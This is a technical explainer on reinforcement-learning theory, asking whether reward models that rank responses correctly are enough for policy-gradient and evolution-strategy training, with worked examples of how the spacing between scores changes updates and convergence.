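# Whether a Correctly Ordered Reward Signal Is Enough for Policy-Gradient Training

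## What a policy gradient does with a score

Policy-gradient methods are reinforcement-learning algorithms that let a model act, score the result, and adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring actions more probable. Researchers call the model the policy because it defines a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the prompt is the situation in which it acts, and researchers usually simplify by treating a complete response as one action. Developers use methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to train pretrained language models to act as chat assistants or solve mathematics problems.

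Developers can seldom write down what they want to maximize, the true reward, so they train on scores from a stand-in, the proxy reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any response. Even rewards that look exact are often proxies. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, point out that automatic checkers for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and that the unit tests used for coding rewards are incomplete.

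An evaluator scores sampled decisions, and training should select the better ones because they score higher. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) openly states the hope behind this, which is that increasing the proxy reward will also increase the true reward. It would be convenient if only the order of the scores mattered, because a person who can reliably tell that one answer beats another often has little idea by how much, and asking for a number may add more noise than information. The standard test of reward models also focuses on order. It measures ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs that a reward model puts in the right order. This is the right test if order is all that training needs. But if training also needs the right spacing, meaning the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, a reward model can have perfect ranking accuracy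 and still push the policy the wrong way.

### From score to update

Take the simplest case: one prompt, a finite list of possible responses, and a fixed score r(a) for each response a. A policy with parameters θ produces response a with probability π(a), and training tries to maximize the expected reward, J = Σ π(a) r(a). Only the probabilities depend on θ. The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇log π(a), and so

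∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a) = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a) = E[ r(a) ∇log π(a) ].

This is the policy-gradient formula. The last expression is an average over responses that the policy produces, so an algorithm can estimate it by sampling a few of them. The factor ∇log π(a) is the direction in parameter space that increases the probability of response a, and the formula multiplies it by the score itself, not by the response's rank. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) builds a series of algorithms on this form, in which a positive multiplier makes the sampled action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

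Used raw, the formula is noisy. If all scores are positive, every sampled response gets a push upward, including the worst, and the good ones come out ahead only because their pushes are larger. The remedy is to subtract a baseline b, a number that does not depend on the response. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the extra term is b Σ ∇π(a), the probabilities always sum to one, and the gradient of a constant is zero. A common choice of baseline is the policy's own expected reward, V = Σ π(a) r(a). What remains after the subtraction is the advantage,

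A(a) = r(a) − V,

and its sign tells whether the update pushes a response up or down. V depends on the policy, so it rises as the policy improves, and a response that was above average early in training can fall below average later without any change in its score.

To see what the push does to probabilities, one has to say how parameters produce them. A softmax policy gives every response an adjustable number, its logit, and makes probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the logits. In a tabular policy each response has a logit of its own that moves independently of the others. Writing θ(a) for that logit, the gradient becomes very simple:

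∂J/∂θ(a) = π(a) A(a).

All of a real language model's responses share the same weights, so the model is not tabular. Shang and colleagues work out an intermediate case, in which each response has a list of features and its logit is a weighted sum of them. The change in a response's logit then combines its own probability times its own advantage, as above, with a contribution from every other response in proportion to how much the two responses' features overlap. A poor response can therefore gain probability because it resembles good ones. Most of the theory on ordering and spacing uses tabular policies or this feature-based version, with exact gradients instead of sampled ones, so experiments are needed to show how far its results apply to language models.

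### Three responses, one order, two spacings

Suppose a policy produces three responses, each with probability one third. Their true rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0. A reward model scores them 1, 0.1 and 0, which is the same order. The average is 0.63 under the true rewards and 0.37 under the reward model. In each case, a response's advantage is its reward minus the average.

| | Best response | Middle response | Worst response |
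|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Advantage under the true reward | +0.37 | +0.27 | −0.63 |
| Proxy reward | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Advantage under the proxy | +0.63 | −0.27 | −0.37 |

The update pushes the middle response up under one set of scores and down by the same amount under the other, so the order of the scores doesn't determine even the direction of the push. It does for the other two responses, because the highest score can't be below the average and the lowest can't be above it. For any score in between, the direction depends on where the average falls, which depends on how the scores are spaced.

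The question therefore arises only when there are at least three different scores. If a checker marks answers only right or wrong, there is one gap between scores, so relative spacing has no meaning. The question applies again when a developer adds partial credit or uses a reward model that outputs any number on a scale.

Two common statistics do not show the difference in the example. The proxy orders all three pairs correctly, so its ranking accuracy is 100%. Razin and colleagues argue that a reward model also needs enough reward variance, a measure of how widely it spreads the scores of responses the policy is likely to produce. The variance here is 0.202 for both sets of scores, because reversing the signs and order of one set of advantages gives the other.

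Is the flipped sign harmful? Following the policy for a few more steps gives a less obvious answer than one might expect. The arithmetic is easiest with the natural policy gradient, a corrected version of the ordinary one that dates from 2001. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, an ordinary gradient step treats all parameter directions alike, although equal changes in two parameters can alter the policy's probabilities by very different amounts. The natural gradient measures distance in terms of the probabilities. It does so by multiplying the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the policy's log-probabilities are to each parameter. For a tabular softmax policy the correction removes the factor π(a), and what remains, according to a lemma in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), is an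 update that simply adds a multiple of the advantage to each logit:

θ(a) ← θ(a) + η A(a),

where η is the step size. In the one-prompt case this amounts to multiplying each probability by exp(η r(a)) and rescaling so that the total is one again. With η = 1, the three responses develop as follows.

| Steps | Probabilities, trained on true reward | Expected true reward | Probabilities, trained on proxy | Expected true reward |
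|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.44, 0.40, 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.56, 0.23, 0.21 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.56, 0.41, 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.00 | 0.97 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00 |

After one step, the policy trained on the proxy is slightly behind the policy trained on the true reward. After three steps it is ahead, and after ten it almost always produces the best response, while the policy trained on the true reward still produces the middle response about a quarter of the time. Under the true reward, the middle response first becomes more likely, and becomes less likely only once the policy's average reward exceeds 0.9. Both policies converge on the best response if training continues long enough.

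Shang and colleagues prove a stronger version of this effect for the ordinary policy gradient, where the factor π(a) amplifies it. A response with a middling reward that starts out more probable than the best one can gain probability and hold training near it for an arbitrarily long time. Scoring such a response too low can then speed up the rise in true reward. They warn that partial credit can slow training when the initial policy is much more likely to produce partly correct answers than fully correct ones. Scoring decent answers low is still not safe in general. The proxy does better in the table because the best response has a probability of one third from the start. Without that response, a proxy that scores a 0.9 answer as 0.1 gives the policy only a weak push toward the decent answer over the useless one.

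### Groups of samples and the pull of the starting model

A language model has far too many possible responses for anyone to compute V exactly. PPO trains a further network to estimate it. GRPO avoids the extra network by sampling a group of n responses to the same prompt and comparing each score with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ).

Standardization means subtracting the group's mean from each score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives the method step by step from the policy-gradient formula, leaving out the division and some safeguards on step size. The result is the plain sampled gradient with the group mean as its baseline. The advantages in a group then sum to zero, so pushes up and pushes down balance, and a group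 in which all responses score the same contributes nothing.

If the three responses in the example form one group, GRPO gives the middle one an advantage of +0.59 under the true rewards and −0.59 under the proxy. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cannot change the sign of an advantage, because the standard deviation is positive, but it does change how much weight different prompts get, which is one reason some versions of GRPO leave it out.

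Many training runs add a KL penalty to the reward. It penalizes the policy for diverging from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The divergence is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. In the objective that Razin and colleagues analyze, training maximizes the expected proxy reward minus a constant times this divergence. The penalty helps to preserve abilities that the model already has. Lambert notes that it has become less common with the turn to reasoning models, and that many training setups for them omit it entirely. When the penalty is used, the objective balances each gain in score against the divergence needed to achieve it, so a gain of 0.1 can have a different effect on the policy than a gain of 0.9, even if the responses are ranked in the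 same order.

### What can be in order, and what order can be enough for

A monotone transformation is any change of scores that keeps their order, such as going from (1, 0.9, 0) to (1, 0.1, 0). A positive affine transformation is a special case that multiplies all scores by the same positive number and adds a constant, so it also keeps their relative spacing. If every r(a) becomes c·r(a) + d, the baseline changes by the same rule, d cancels, and every advantage is multiplied by c. This has the same effect as changing the learning rate, unless the objective also includes a penalty term. A general monotone transformation can change the ratios between advantages and, as the example shows, their signs. Some optimizers deliberately discard spacing with a rank transform, which replaces each score in a sample with a fixed value for its rank.

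"Correctly ordered" is itself ambiguous, because an evaluator may order single outcomes, actions or whole policies.

When an action's outcome depends on chance, an evaluator can rank every outcome correctly and still rank the actions wrongly. Suppose that one action always yields 0.5, and another yields 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The first action has the higher expected reward, 0.5 against 0.4. Squaring all the scores keeps the outcomes in the same order, but it lowers the first action's expected reward to 0.25 and leaves the second's at 0.4, so the second action now ranks higher.

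Ordering whole policies correctly is harder still, even when outcomes are deterministic, because a policy can choose its actions at random. Suppose one policy always gives the middle response and another tosses a fair coin between the best and the worst. The first has an expected reward of 0.9 under the true rewards and the second 0.5, but under the proxy they have 0.1 and 0.5, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order. To match the middle response, a mixture of best and worst must contain the best response 90% of the time under the true rewards, but only 10% of the time under the proxy. The relative spacing of the scores determines these break-even points, and only a positive affine change of scores preserves all of them. In a one-step problem, therefore, no other change keeps every pair of policies in order.

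In tasks with many steps, slightly more changes to the reward function preserve the order of all policies, but an arbitrary monotone change still may not. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves exactly which changes do. The reward can be multiplied by a positive number, or redistributed among the possible next states without altering its expected value. It can also be changed by potential shaping, which adds bonuses and penalties for passing through particular states that cancel over the whole task.

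A correctly ordered proxy could be "enough" in three senses. First, it could bring training to the same final policy as the true reward. Second, and more ambitiously, it could get there by the same path and at the same speed. Third, it could lead to the same trade-offs when the policy can't settle on the best response because a penalty holds it back, outcomes are uncertain, or the best response is out of reach. The proxy in the table above meets the first standard but fails the second, although its path is quicker. The coin toss shows that it also fails the third.

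People who disagree about ordering are often applying different standards from among these, and their positions come down to three.

- **Ranking is enough.** If the evaluator puts the actions in the right order, training will end at the best one, whatever the gaps. The nearest thing to a theorem behind this view comes from Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*. They study policies whose features are too few to reproduce the rewards exactly, and prove that the ordinary softmax policy gradient still reaches the best action if the features can reproduce the order of the rewards and meet one further condition. The size of the error in fitting the rewards does not decide the matter. Training in their setting uses the true rewards throughout, so the result does not by itself license a proxy with the wrong gaps.
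- **Ranking fixes the destination, and spacing fixes the speed and the path.** Razin and colleagues supply the main evidence, a proof that a reward model with perfect ranking accuracy can make training arbitrarily slow if it barely separates the responses that the policy is likely to give.
- **Spacing is part of the goal.** The gaps between scores express how much of one outcome is worth risking for another, so a proxy that changes them has changed what the policy is for, even if it never puts a single pair of responses in the wrong order.

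## Ranks instead of scores in evolution strategies

Researchers who optimize without derivatives have deliberately ignored the spacing between scores for decades. Evolution strategies, which Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel introduced in the 1960s and 1970s, originally tested a batch of candidate solutions, kept the best and made slightly altered copies of them. Only the order of the scores determined which candidates survived. Modern versions use the same gradient formula as policy gradients, and many still replace the scores in it with ranks. Their record is the best practical evidence that ranking can be enough.

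### From perturbed parameters to an update

An evolution strategy tests different models, rather than different responses from one model as a policy gradient does. One step of the common version works as follows.

1. Take the current parameters θ and draw N random vectors ε₁, …, ε_N from a standard normal distribution.
2. Build N altered models with parameters θ + σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the perturbations.
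3. Run each altered model on the task and record a single number, its fitness Fᵢ.
4. Move θ toward the perturbations that scored well: θ ← θ + α · (1/N) Σ Fᵢ εᵢ, where α is the learning rate.

Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, derive the last step in the same way as the policy gradient. They treat each candidate z as a sample from a search distribution π(z|θ) and maximize the expected fitness, which gives

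∇J = E[ f(z) ∇log π(z|θ) ].

For a normal distribution centered on θ, the factor ∇log π is ε/σ, so the formula reduces to the average of fitness times perturbation. The search distribution replaces the policy, and a complete parameter vector replaces a response. Natural evolution strategies apply the natural-gradient correction and adjust the width and shape of the search distribution as well as its center.

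Raw fitness makes this estimate noisy, and a baseline helps here too. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (Sun, Schaul and colleagues, 2009) derives the baseline that minimizes the variance of the update, but still combines it with fitness shaping, which discards the raw scores.

### Utilities in place of scores

Fitness shaping sorts the candidates from best (k = 1) to worst (k = N) and gives the k-th one a fixed utility:

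u_k = max(0, ln(N/2 + 1) − ln k) / Σⱼ max(0, ln(N/2 + 1) − ln j) − 1/N.

With a population of four, N/2 + 1 is 3. The numerators are ln 3 = 1.099 for the best candidate, ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.405 for the second, and zero for the other two. Dividing by their sum, 1.504, gives 0.73, 0.27, 0 and 0. Subtracting 1/4 leaves utilities of about 0.48, 0.02, −0.25 and −0.25. The second candidate therefore has almost no effect on the update, which moves toward the best candidate and away from the two worst, weighting those two equally however bad they are.

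The table sets these utilities beside two alternatives, standardized scores and evenly spaced ranks, for four candidates that score 1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Standardized score | +1.10 | +0.87 | −0.75 | −1.21 |
| Standardized score if the best had scored 1,000 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Utility in natural evolution strategies | +0.48 | +0.02 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
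| Evenly spaced rank | +1.00 | +0.33 | −0.33 | −1.00 |

One advantage of ranks is that the update is invariant to any order-preserving transformation of fitness. If a designer cubes the fitness or takes its exponential, the same random draws produce the same update, so a learning rate that suits one version suits all of them. Standardizing the scores gives this invariance only for positive affine transformations.

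The other is protection from extreme scores. When one candidate scores 1,000, standardization keeps the update from exploding but pushes the other candidates' values close together. The second-best candidate drops from +0.87 to −0.58, almost the same as the worst. The two rank-based rows do not change.

Wierstra and colleagues add that in their experience the choice of utility function "has not been crucial to performance", provided that it is monotone and uses ranks instead of raw fitness, as a linear function of rank does. They report no comparison to support this, and their remark concerns a search for the single best point of a function. If they are right, the exact gaps mostly don't matter for such a search as long as the order is correct.

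### An objective that moves with the population

A candidate's rank-based utility depends on which other candidates the algorithm drew. In *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms*, Ollivier, Arnold, Auger and Hansen (2017) gave this utility a precise meaning in terms of quantiles. Ackermann and Peluchetti (2026) point out in *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* that this framework covers natural evolution strategies and several related optimizers.

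For a candidate z, let Q(z) be the share of the current search distribution that scores below z. The designer picks an increasing function w, and z receives the weight w(Q(z)). At each step, the algorithm holds these weights fixed and takes a natural-gradient step that raises the expected weight under the search distribution. It then recomputes Q from the new distribution and repeats. With a finite population, a candidate's rank gives an estimate of its Q.

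If w(Q) = Q, the expected weight is the probability that a candidate from the adjusted distribution beats one from the current distribution. The current distribution changes at each step, so the objective changes slightly too. A candidate with a score of 0.6 may beat 95% of the population early in training but only 30% later, so its weight would fall from 0.95 to 0.3.

In a policy gradient, the baseline V also rises during training, but it shifts all advantages equally, so the gap between any two responses stays the same. With ranks, the gap changes as the population does. If w(Q) = Q, the gap between two candidates' weights is the share of the population that scores between them. The same two scores can therefore get very different weights when much of the population scores between them, and nearly equal weights a few hundred steps later, when most of the population scores above both.

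Ollivier and colleagues prove that the search makes progress in a fixed sense, even though its objective keeps moving, for one family of weights, those that give 1 to the best fraction q of the distribution and 0 to the rest. With these weights, the score that separates the best fraction from the rest never falls. If that score is m, a step that raises the expected weight puts more than a fraction q of the new distribution above m, so the new dividing score can't be lower than m. The theorem applies to an idealized search with infinitely small steps and an infinite population.

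This is progress in a quantile of the scores, and the average can still fall. Suppose the best quarter of the population scores 0.6 and everyone else 0.5. Later, 30% score 0.7 and the rest score 0. The score that the best quarter reaches has risen from 0.6 to 0.7, while the average has dropped from 0.525 to 0.21. That suits someone who wants one excellent candidate, but it is a worse result for expected reward, which is what a policy gradient maximizes.

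### Why the gaps often matter so little

Such different utilities can work about equally well because fitness is nearly linear around the current parameters when perturbations are small: F(θ + σε) ≈ F(θ) + σ g·ε, where g is the gradient of fitness. The score then depends only on the component of ε along g. The other components are independent of the score and zero on average, so they cancel in the long run however the scores are converted into weights. Weighting candidates by any increasing function of their scores, including ranks, therefore gives an average update that points exactly along g.

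Under these conditions, discarding the gaps between scores does not change the update's direction. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that large models can satisfy these conditions. If fitness is smooth near the current parameters and σ shrinks fast enough as the number of parameters grows, an evolution strategy's raw-score update converges to the ordinary gradient of fitness.

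Ranks make the length of the update independent of the size of g, because the best of four candidates gets 0.48 however large or small its lead. With raw scores, the length is proportional to the size of g, so the steps shrink as the model nears an optimum. A designer who uses ranks has to shrink the steps in some other way.

The argument depends on small, symmetric perturbations. A choice among three discrete responses is neither small nor symmetric, so the spacing between rewards could reverse the push on the middle response in the earlier example.

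With wide perturbations, the gaps between scores start to matter in evolution strategies too, and can change which solution the search reaches. Ackermann and Peluchetti compare a standard evolution strategy, which minimizes the average loss F over perturbed parameters, with a method that weights each candidate by exp(−βF), for a positive constant β. Both methods put all candidates in the same order. One test used the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a sharp minimum of 0 at (1, 1) and a broad valley near the origin, where the loss is about 1. As the perturbations grew wider, the optimum of the average loss moved toward the valley, while the optimum under exponential weights stayed near the true minimum. On Acrobot, a simulated control task, exponential weights also led to a solution that was more sensitive to changes in its parameters.

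Whether the valley or the sharp minimum is better depends on how much a near miss should count, and only the gaps between scores carry that information. Natural evolution strategies can narrow their search distribution as they approach an optimum, which removes most of this difference. This may partly explain why Wierstra and colleagues found the choice of utilities unimportant.

### From ranks to standardized scores in language models

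Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to neural networks that control simulated robots and play Atari games. They replaced scores with centered ranks, evenly spaced values from −0.5 to 0.5, to limit the influence of outliers and avoid getting stuck early in poor local optima. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) trains networks whose units communicate by discrete pulses, and uses centered ranks so that the scale of the update does not depend on absolute fitness. Ackermann and Peluchetti treat the choice between raw and ranked scores as another setting to tune for each test function.

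Most recent work on language models has moved to standardized scores, which keep the relative spacing within a population. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned every parameter of models with up to 8 billion parameters, using populations of only 30. They left out the rank transform to keep the algorithm simple and listed it among the additions that might improve results later. On Countdown, where a model must reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers, their method beat PPO and GRPO on all seven models they tried. Qwen-2.5-3B, for instance, reached 60.5% accuracy with their method, compared with 32.5% with the better GRPO setting and 20.1% with PPO.

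*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) describes the same standardized update, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) also standardizes. *EA4LLM* (2025) supports either standardized scores or evenly spaced ranks from −1 to 1. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) proposes subtracting the other candidates' scores as a baseline, which leaves the expected update unchanged. Researchers thus seem to have moved away from ranks more for simplicity than because of any finding that ranks do worse.

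Most of the available comparisons are between standardized and raw scores. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared the two with everything else equal. Standardized scores gave higher training rewards at every evaluation after the start. Standardizing both subtracts the mean and rescales, so the test doesn't show which of the two helped. Their broader results are less favorable to evolution strategies than those of Qiu and colleagues. On average, GRPO gained more in single-attempt accuracy, while evolution strategies did better when a model had 16 or 32 attempts at each problem.

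Sarkar and colleagues made the most radical use of order when they trained a small language model from scratch, entirely in integer arithmetic. They tested each perturbation in both directions, θ + σε and θ − σε, and kept only the sign of the difference in fitness: 1 if the first did better, −1 if the second did, and 0 for a tie. Their largest population had 1,048,576 members, which gave about half a million comparisons per update.

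The model reached 3.40 bits per byte on held-out text, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. A Transformer of the same depth and width, trained with ordinary gradients, reached 3.58. The result shows that better-or-worse comparisons alone can train a language model from random initialization. It doesn't isolate the effect of dropping magnitudes, because the two networks had different architectures and the largest population needed around 180 times as many GPU-hours. The team also used a fixed schedule to reduce the share of parameters that changed at each step, which made the steps smaller over time in a way that signs alone can't.

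For fine-tuning, the same team kept the gaps between scores instead of using ranks. They subtracted the population's average score on each question, divided by a single standard deviation shared by all questions, and averaged the results for each candidate. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 edition.

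The clearest evidence that losing magnitudes can hurt comes from very small populations. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) tested two perturbations per step, each in both directions, and standardized the two differences in accuracy between directions. Standardizing any two unequal numbers gives +1 and −1, so with two values it is a rank transform. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on grade-school mathematics and on question classification, and accuracy collapsed toward zero in all six combinations. With raw differences, none collapsed and five improved. Cho and Han attribute the contrast to the size of the updates, because raw updates shrink when the differences are small and standardized updates do not.

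Their formula may also have caused the collapse. Suppose that one perturbation improves accuracy by 3 questions out of 16 and the other by 1. Raw differences would move the model toward both. Standardization subtracts the average first, so the second perturbation gets −1 and the model moves away from it even though it improved accuracy. The sign rule of Sarkar and colleagues would have given both +1. The collapse is therefore strong evidence against standardizing two differences, but weaker evidence against relying on order in general.

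### The designer's spacing

After a rank transform, the update still depends on spacing, because it multiplies each perturbation by a numerical weight. The designer, rather than the evaluator, chooses the gaps between these weights. In the table of four candidates, the second-best gets 4% of the winner's weight under the natural evolution strategies formula and 33% under evenly spaced ranks.

With larger populations, the two schemes can even give the same candidate opposite signs. The fifth-best of ten candidates gets −0.06 from the formula and +0.11 from evenly spaced ranks, so the formula moves the parameters away from it and evenly spaced ranks move them toward it. This is the same problem as with the middle response, and perfect ordering doesn't solve it here either.

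Replacing scores with evenly spaced ranks helps when the gaps between scores are meaningless or wildly uneven, but it also erases real differences in the size of those gaps. In the table, the step from 0.9 to 1 becomes equal to the step from 0.2 to 0.9. Ranking also places nearly tied candidates as far apart as any other neighbors in the ranking, which is a bigger problem when the evaluations are noisy.

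### Ranking models is not ranking responses

An evolution strategy ranks complete parameter vectors, and each vector's fitness is usually a total or an average over many prompts. The sizes of the gaps between the evaluator's scores therefore affect fitness before the vectors are ranked.

The earlier comparison between always giving the middle response and tossing a coin between the best and the worst therefore also applies to models that answer several prompts. Under the true rewards, a model that gives the middle response on two prompts ranks above one that gives the best response on one and the worst on the other. The proxy reverses this ranking even though it orders every response correctly, so fitness shaping rewards the wrong model.

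The invariance that Wierstra and colleagues describe holds for monotone changes to a candidate's final fitness, but not to the scores that make up that fitness. A rank-based evolution strategy therefore needs a reward model with the right gaps between scores when it averages over prompts on which candidates perform differently. This averaging does no harm with a checker that marks answers only right or wrong, because a candidate's fitness is then the share of prompts it answers correctly. The strategy's success is also weak evidence about replacing the scores of individual responses with ranks in a method such as GRPO, where each rank would determine how strongly to push one response and there is no symmetric set of perturbations to average out the difference.

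## Proofs that a correct ordering leads to the best action

The theoretical case for ordering in policy gradients relies on a short inequality, which explains how training on a proxy reward can make a good response less likely and still raise the true reward.

### The covariance inequality

Take a single prompt, a true reward r(a), and a proxy s(a) that puts all actions in the same order as r. Suppose that a tabular policy follows the natural gradient of the proxy, so that each action's logit moves in proportion to its advantage under s. If the steps are very small, each probability changes at the rate

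dπ(a)/dt = π(a) (s(a) − E[s]),

where E[s] is the policy's current average proxy score. The expected true reward is Σ π(a) r(a), so it changes at the rate

dE[r]/dt = Σ π(a) r(a) (s(a) − E[s]) = E[s r] − E[s] E[r] = Cov(s, r).

This covariance is never negative if s and r agree on the order. The proof takes two lines:

Cov(s, r) = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ π(i) π(j) (s(i) − s(j)) (r(i) − r(j)),

and the two differences in each term never have opposite signs, so no term is negative.

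In the earlier example with three equally likely responses, the true rewards were 1, 0.9 and 0 and the proxy scores were 1, 0.1 and 0. Their covariance is 0.131, so the true reward rises even though the middle response loses probability. Training on the true reward would raise it faster at first, at a rate of 0.202. The gaps between proxy scores affect the rate but can't make it negative when the ordering is correct.

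The inequality also holds for large steps. A step of size η multiplies each probability by exp(η s(a)) and rescales the results, which changes the expected true reward by Cov(exp(ηs), r) / E[exp(ηs)]. This change is never negative, because exp(ηs) ranks the actions in the same order as s.

A single misordered pair breaks the guarantee. If s reverses two actions, a policy that puts nearly all its probability on those two has a negative covariance, and its true reward falls. If each prompt has its own logits, the rate of change in true reward over many prompts is the average of the covariances for the individual prompts, so only the order within each prompt matters.

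### Where tabular training ends

A reward that never falls could still level off too early. To rule this out, compare the best action with any other action a after t steps of the natural gradient:

πₜ(best) / πₜ(a) = π₀(best) / π₀(a) × exp(η t (s(best) − s(a))).

The exponent grows without limit for every other action, so the probability of the best action, which is the same under s and r, approaches one. This limit depends only on which action ranks first. The guarantee that true reward never falls during training also depends on the order of the other actions.

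For the ordinary policy gradient, that promise fails. Its extra factor π(a) turns the covariance into

Σ π(a)² (s(a) − E[s]) (r(a) − E[r]),

which can be negative. Suppose that the policy in the example gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The middle response is above average under the true reward and below average under the proxy. Squaring the probabilities gives it 64 times the weight of either other response, and the sum comes to about −0.001. The true reward falls, although the proxy ranks everything correctly.

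The setback is temporary. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proved that the ordinary gradient, computed exactly, eventually brings a tabular softmax policy to the highest-scoring action. When the policy is trained on s, that action is again the best one under r. The covariance still determines how fast the sum of all logits weighted by their true rewards, Σ r(a) θ(a), rises, since its rate of increase is exactly Cov(s, r).

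### Three examples with too few features

A real model can't change each logit separately. Mei and colleagues (2023) study the feature-based policies introduced earlier, in which changing one action's logit also changes others. Training adjusts θ, the weights on the features.

Theorists had usually analyzed such policies through the approximation error, the distance between the true rewards and the closest rewards that a weighted sum of the features can produce. They bounded the policy's shortfall by a multiple of this error plus an optimization error that shrinks with training. Mei and colleagues show with small examples that the approximation error doesn't determine where training ends. Each example has four actions, with rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6, and two features per action. The examples differ only in which action has which features.

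| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the best action (reward 9) | (0, −2) | (0, −2) | (−1, 0) |
| Features of the second action (8) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −2) |
| Features of the third action (7) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Features of the worst action (6) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Approximation error | 14.23 | 14.32 | 14.56 |
| Can the features reproduce the order? | Yes | No | Yes |
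| Ordinary gradient ends at reward | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Projected rewards, best to worst action | 4.4, −0.8, −2.2, 1.6 | 4, −2, −1, 2 | −0.6, 3.6, −1.8, 1.2 |
| Natural gradient ends at reward | 9 | 9 | 8 |

Every policy here is within 3 of the best, so a bound based on an error of 14 gives no useful information. The errors are also nearly equal even though the results are opposite.

The order of the rewards explains the ordinary gradient's results. In Example 1, weights of (−1, −1) give the actions scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, which is the right order. In Example 3, weights of (−3, −1) give scores of 3, 2, −1 and −6, which is also the right order. No weights give the right order in Example 2, where the scores are −2w₂, w₂, −w₁ and 2w₁. To put the best action above the second, w₂ must be negative, and to put the third above the worst, w₁ must be negative. The second action then has a negative score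 and the third a positive one, so those two are in the wrong order.

Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, prove that training in Example 2 can get permanently stuck. The best action's logit minus the second's is −3θ₂. Once θ₂ exceeds 1, every further update increases θ₂, so the best action's logit falls further below the second's.

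### The theorem for the natural gradient

Mei and colleagues' version of the natural gradient uses least squares to find the weights w whose scores are closest to the true rewards, then adds ηw to θ. The fitted scores are the projected rewards in the table. Every step adds the same multiple of them to the logits, so the ratio argument from the tabular case applies, with projected rewards in place of s.

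This proves the theorem that the natural gradient reaches the best action from every starting point if and only if that action has the strictly highest projected reward. The order of the other actions does not matter. Training succeeds in Example 1 even though the projection ranks the worst action second. In Example 3, the projection ranks the second action first, and training ends at that action.

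### The theorem for the ordinary gradient, and its repair

Mei and colleagues state two conditions for the ordinary gradient. First, some weighted sum of the features must rank the actions in the same order as the true reward. Second, the features must satisfy a non-domination condition, which requires each action's feature list to have a larger dot product with itself than with any other action's list. In symbols, xᵢ·xᵢ > xᵢ·xⱼ for every pair of different actions i and j, where xᵢ is the feature list of action i. Their theorem is that, under these conditions, training reaches the best action from any starting point.

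The proof first shows that with small enough steps the expected reward keeps rising and the policy settles on a single action. It then shows that if the weights w give scores r′ in the right order, each update moves θ along w by η Cov(r′, r), which is never negative by the covariance inequality. The last part, meant to rule out settling on a worse action, is wrong. Mei and colleagues later found a counterexample themselves, which Lin and colleagues report.

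The counterexample has three actions with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and features of (0, −1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). Both conditions hold. If training starts from large, equal, positive weights, the policy nearly always picks the middle action, occasionally the worst and almost never the best. The updates mostly shift probability from the worst action to the middle one, which moves θ in the direction (−0.4, 0.6). A step of (−0.4, 0.6) lowers the worst action's logit by 0.4 and the best action's by 0.6. The best action therefore becomes less likely relative to even the worst, and its probability never recovers.

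Lin and colleagues replace non-domination with a different condition, which excludes this. For every action i and any two actions j and k that are worse than i, they require

(xᵢ − xⱼ)·(x_best − x_k) ≥ 0,

with strict inequality if i is the best action or if j and k are the same. In words, shifting the policy from a worse action toward a better one must not lower the best action relative to any action below the better one. Together with the order condition, this guarantees that the ordinary gradient reaches the best action from any start. Tabular policies meet the condition automatically, and so does Example 1.

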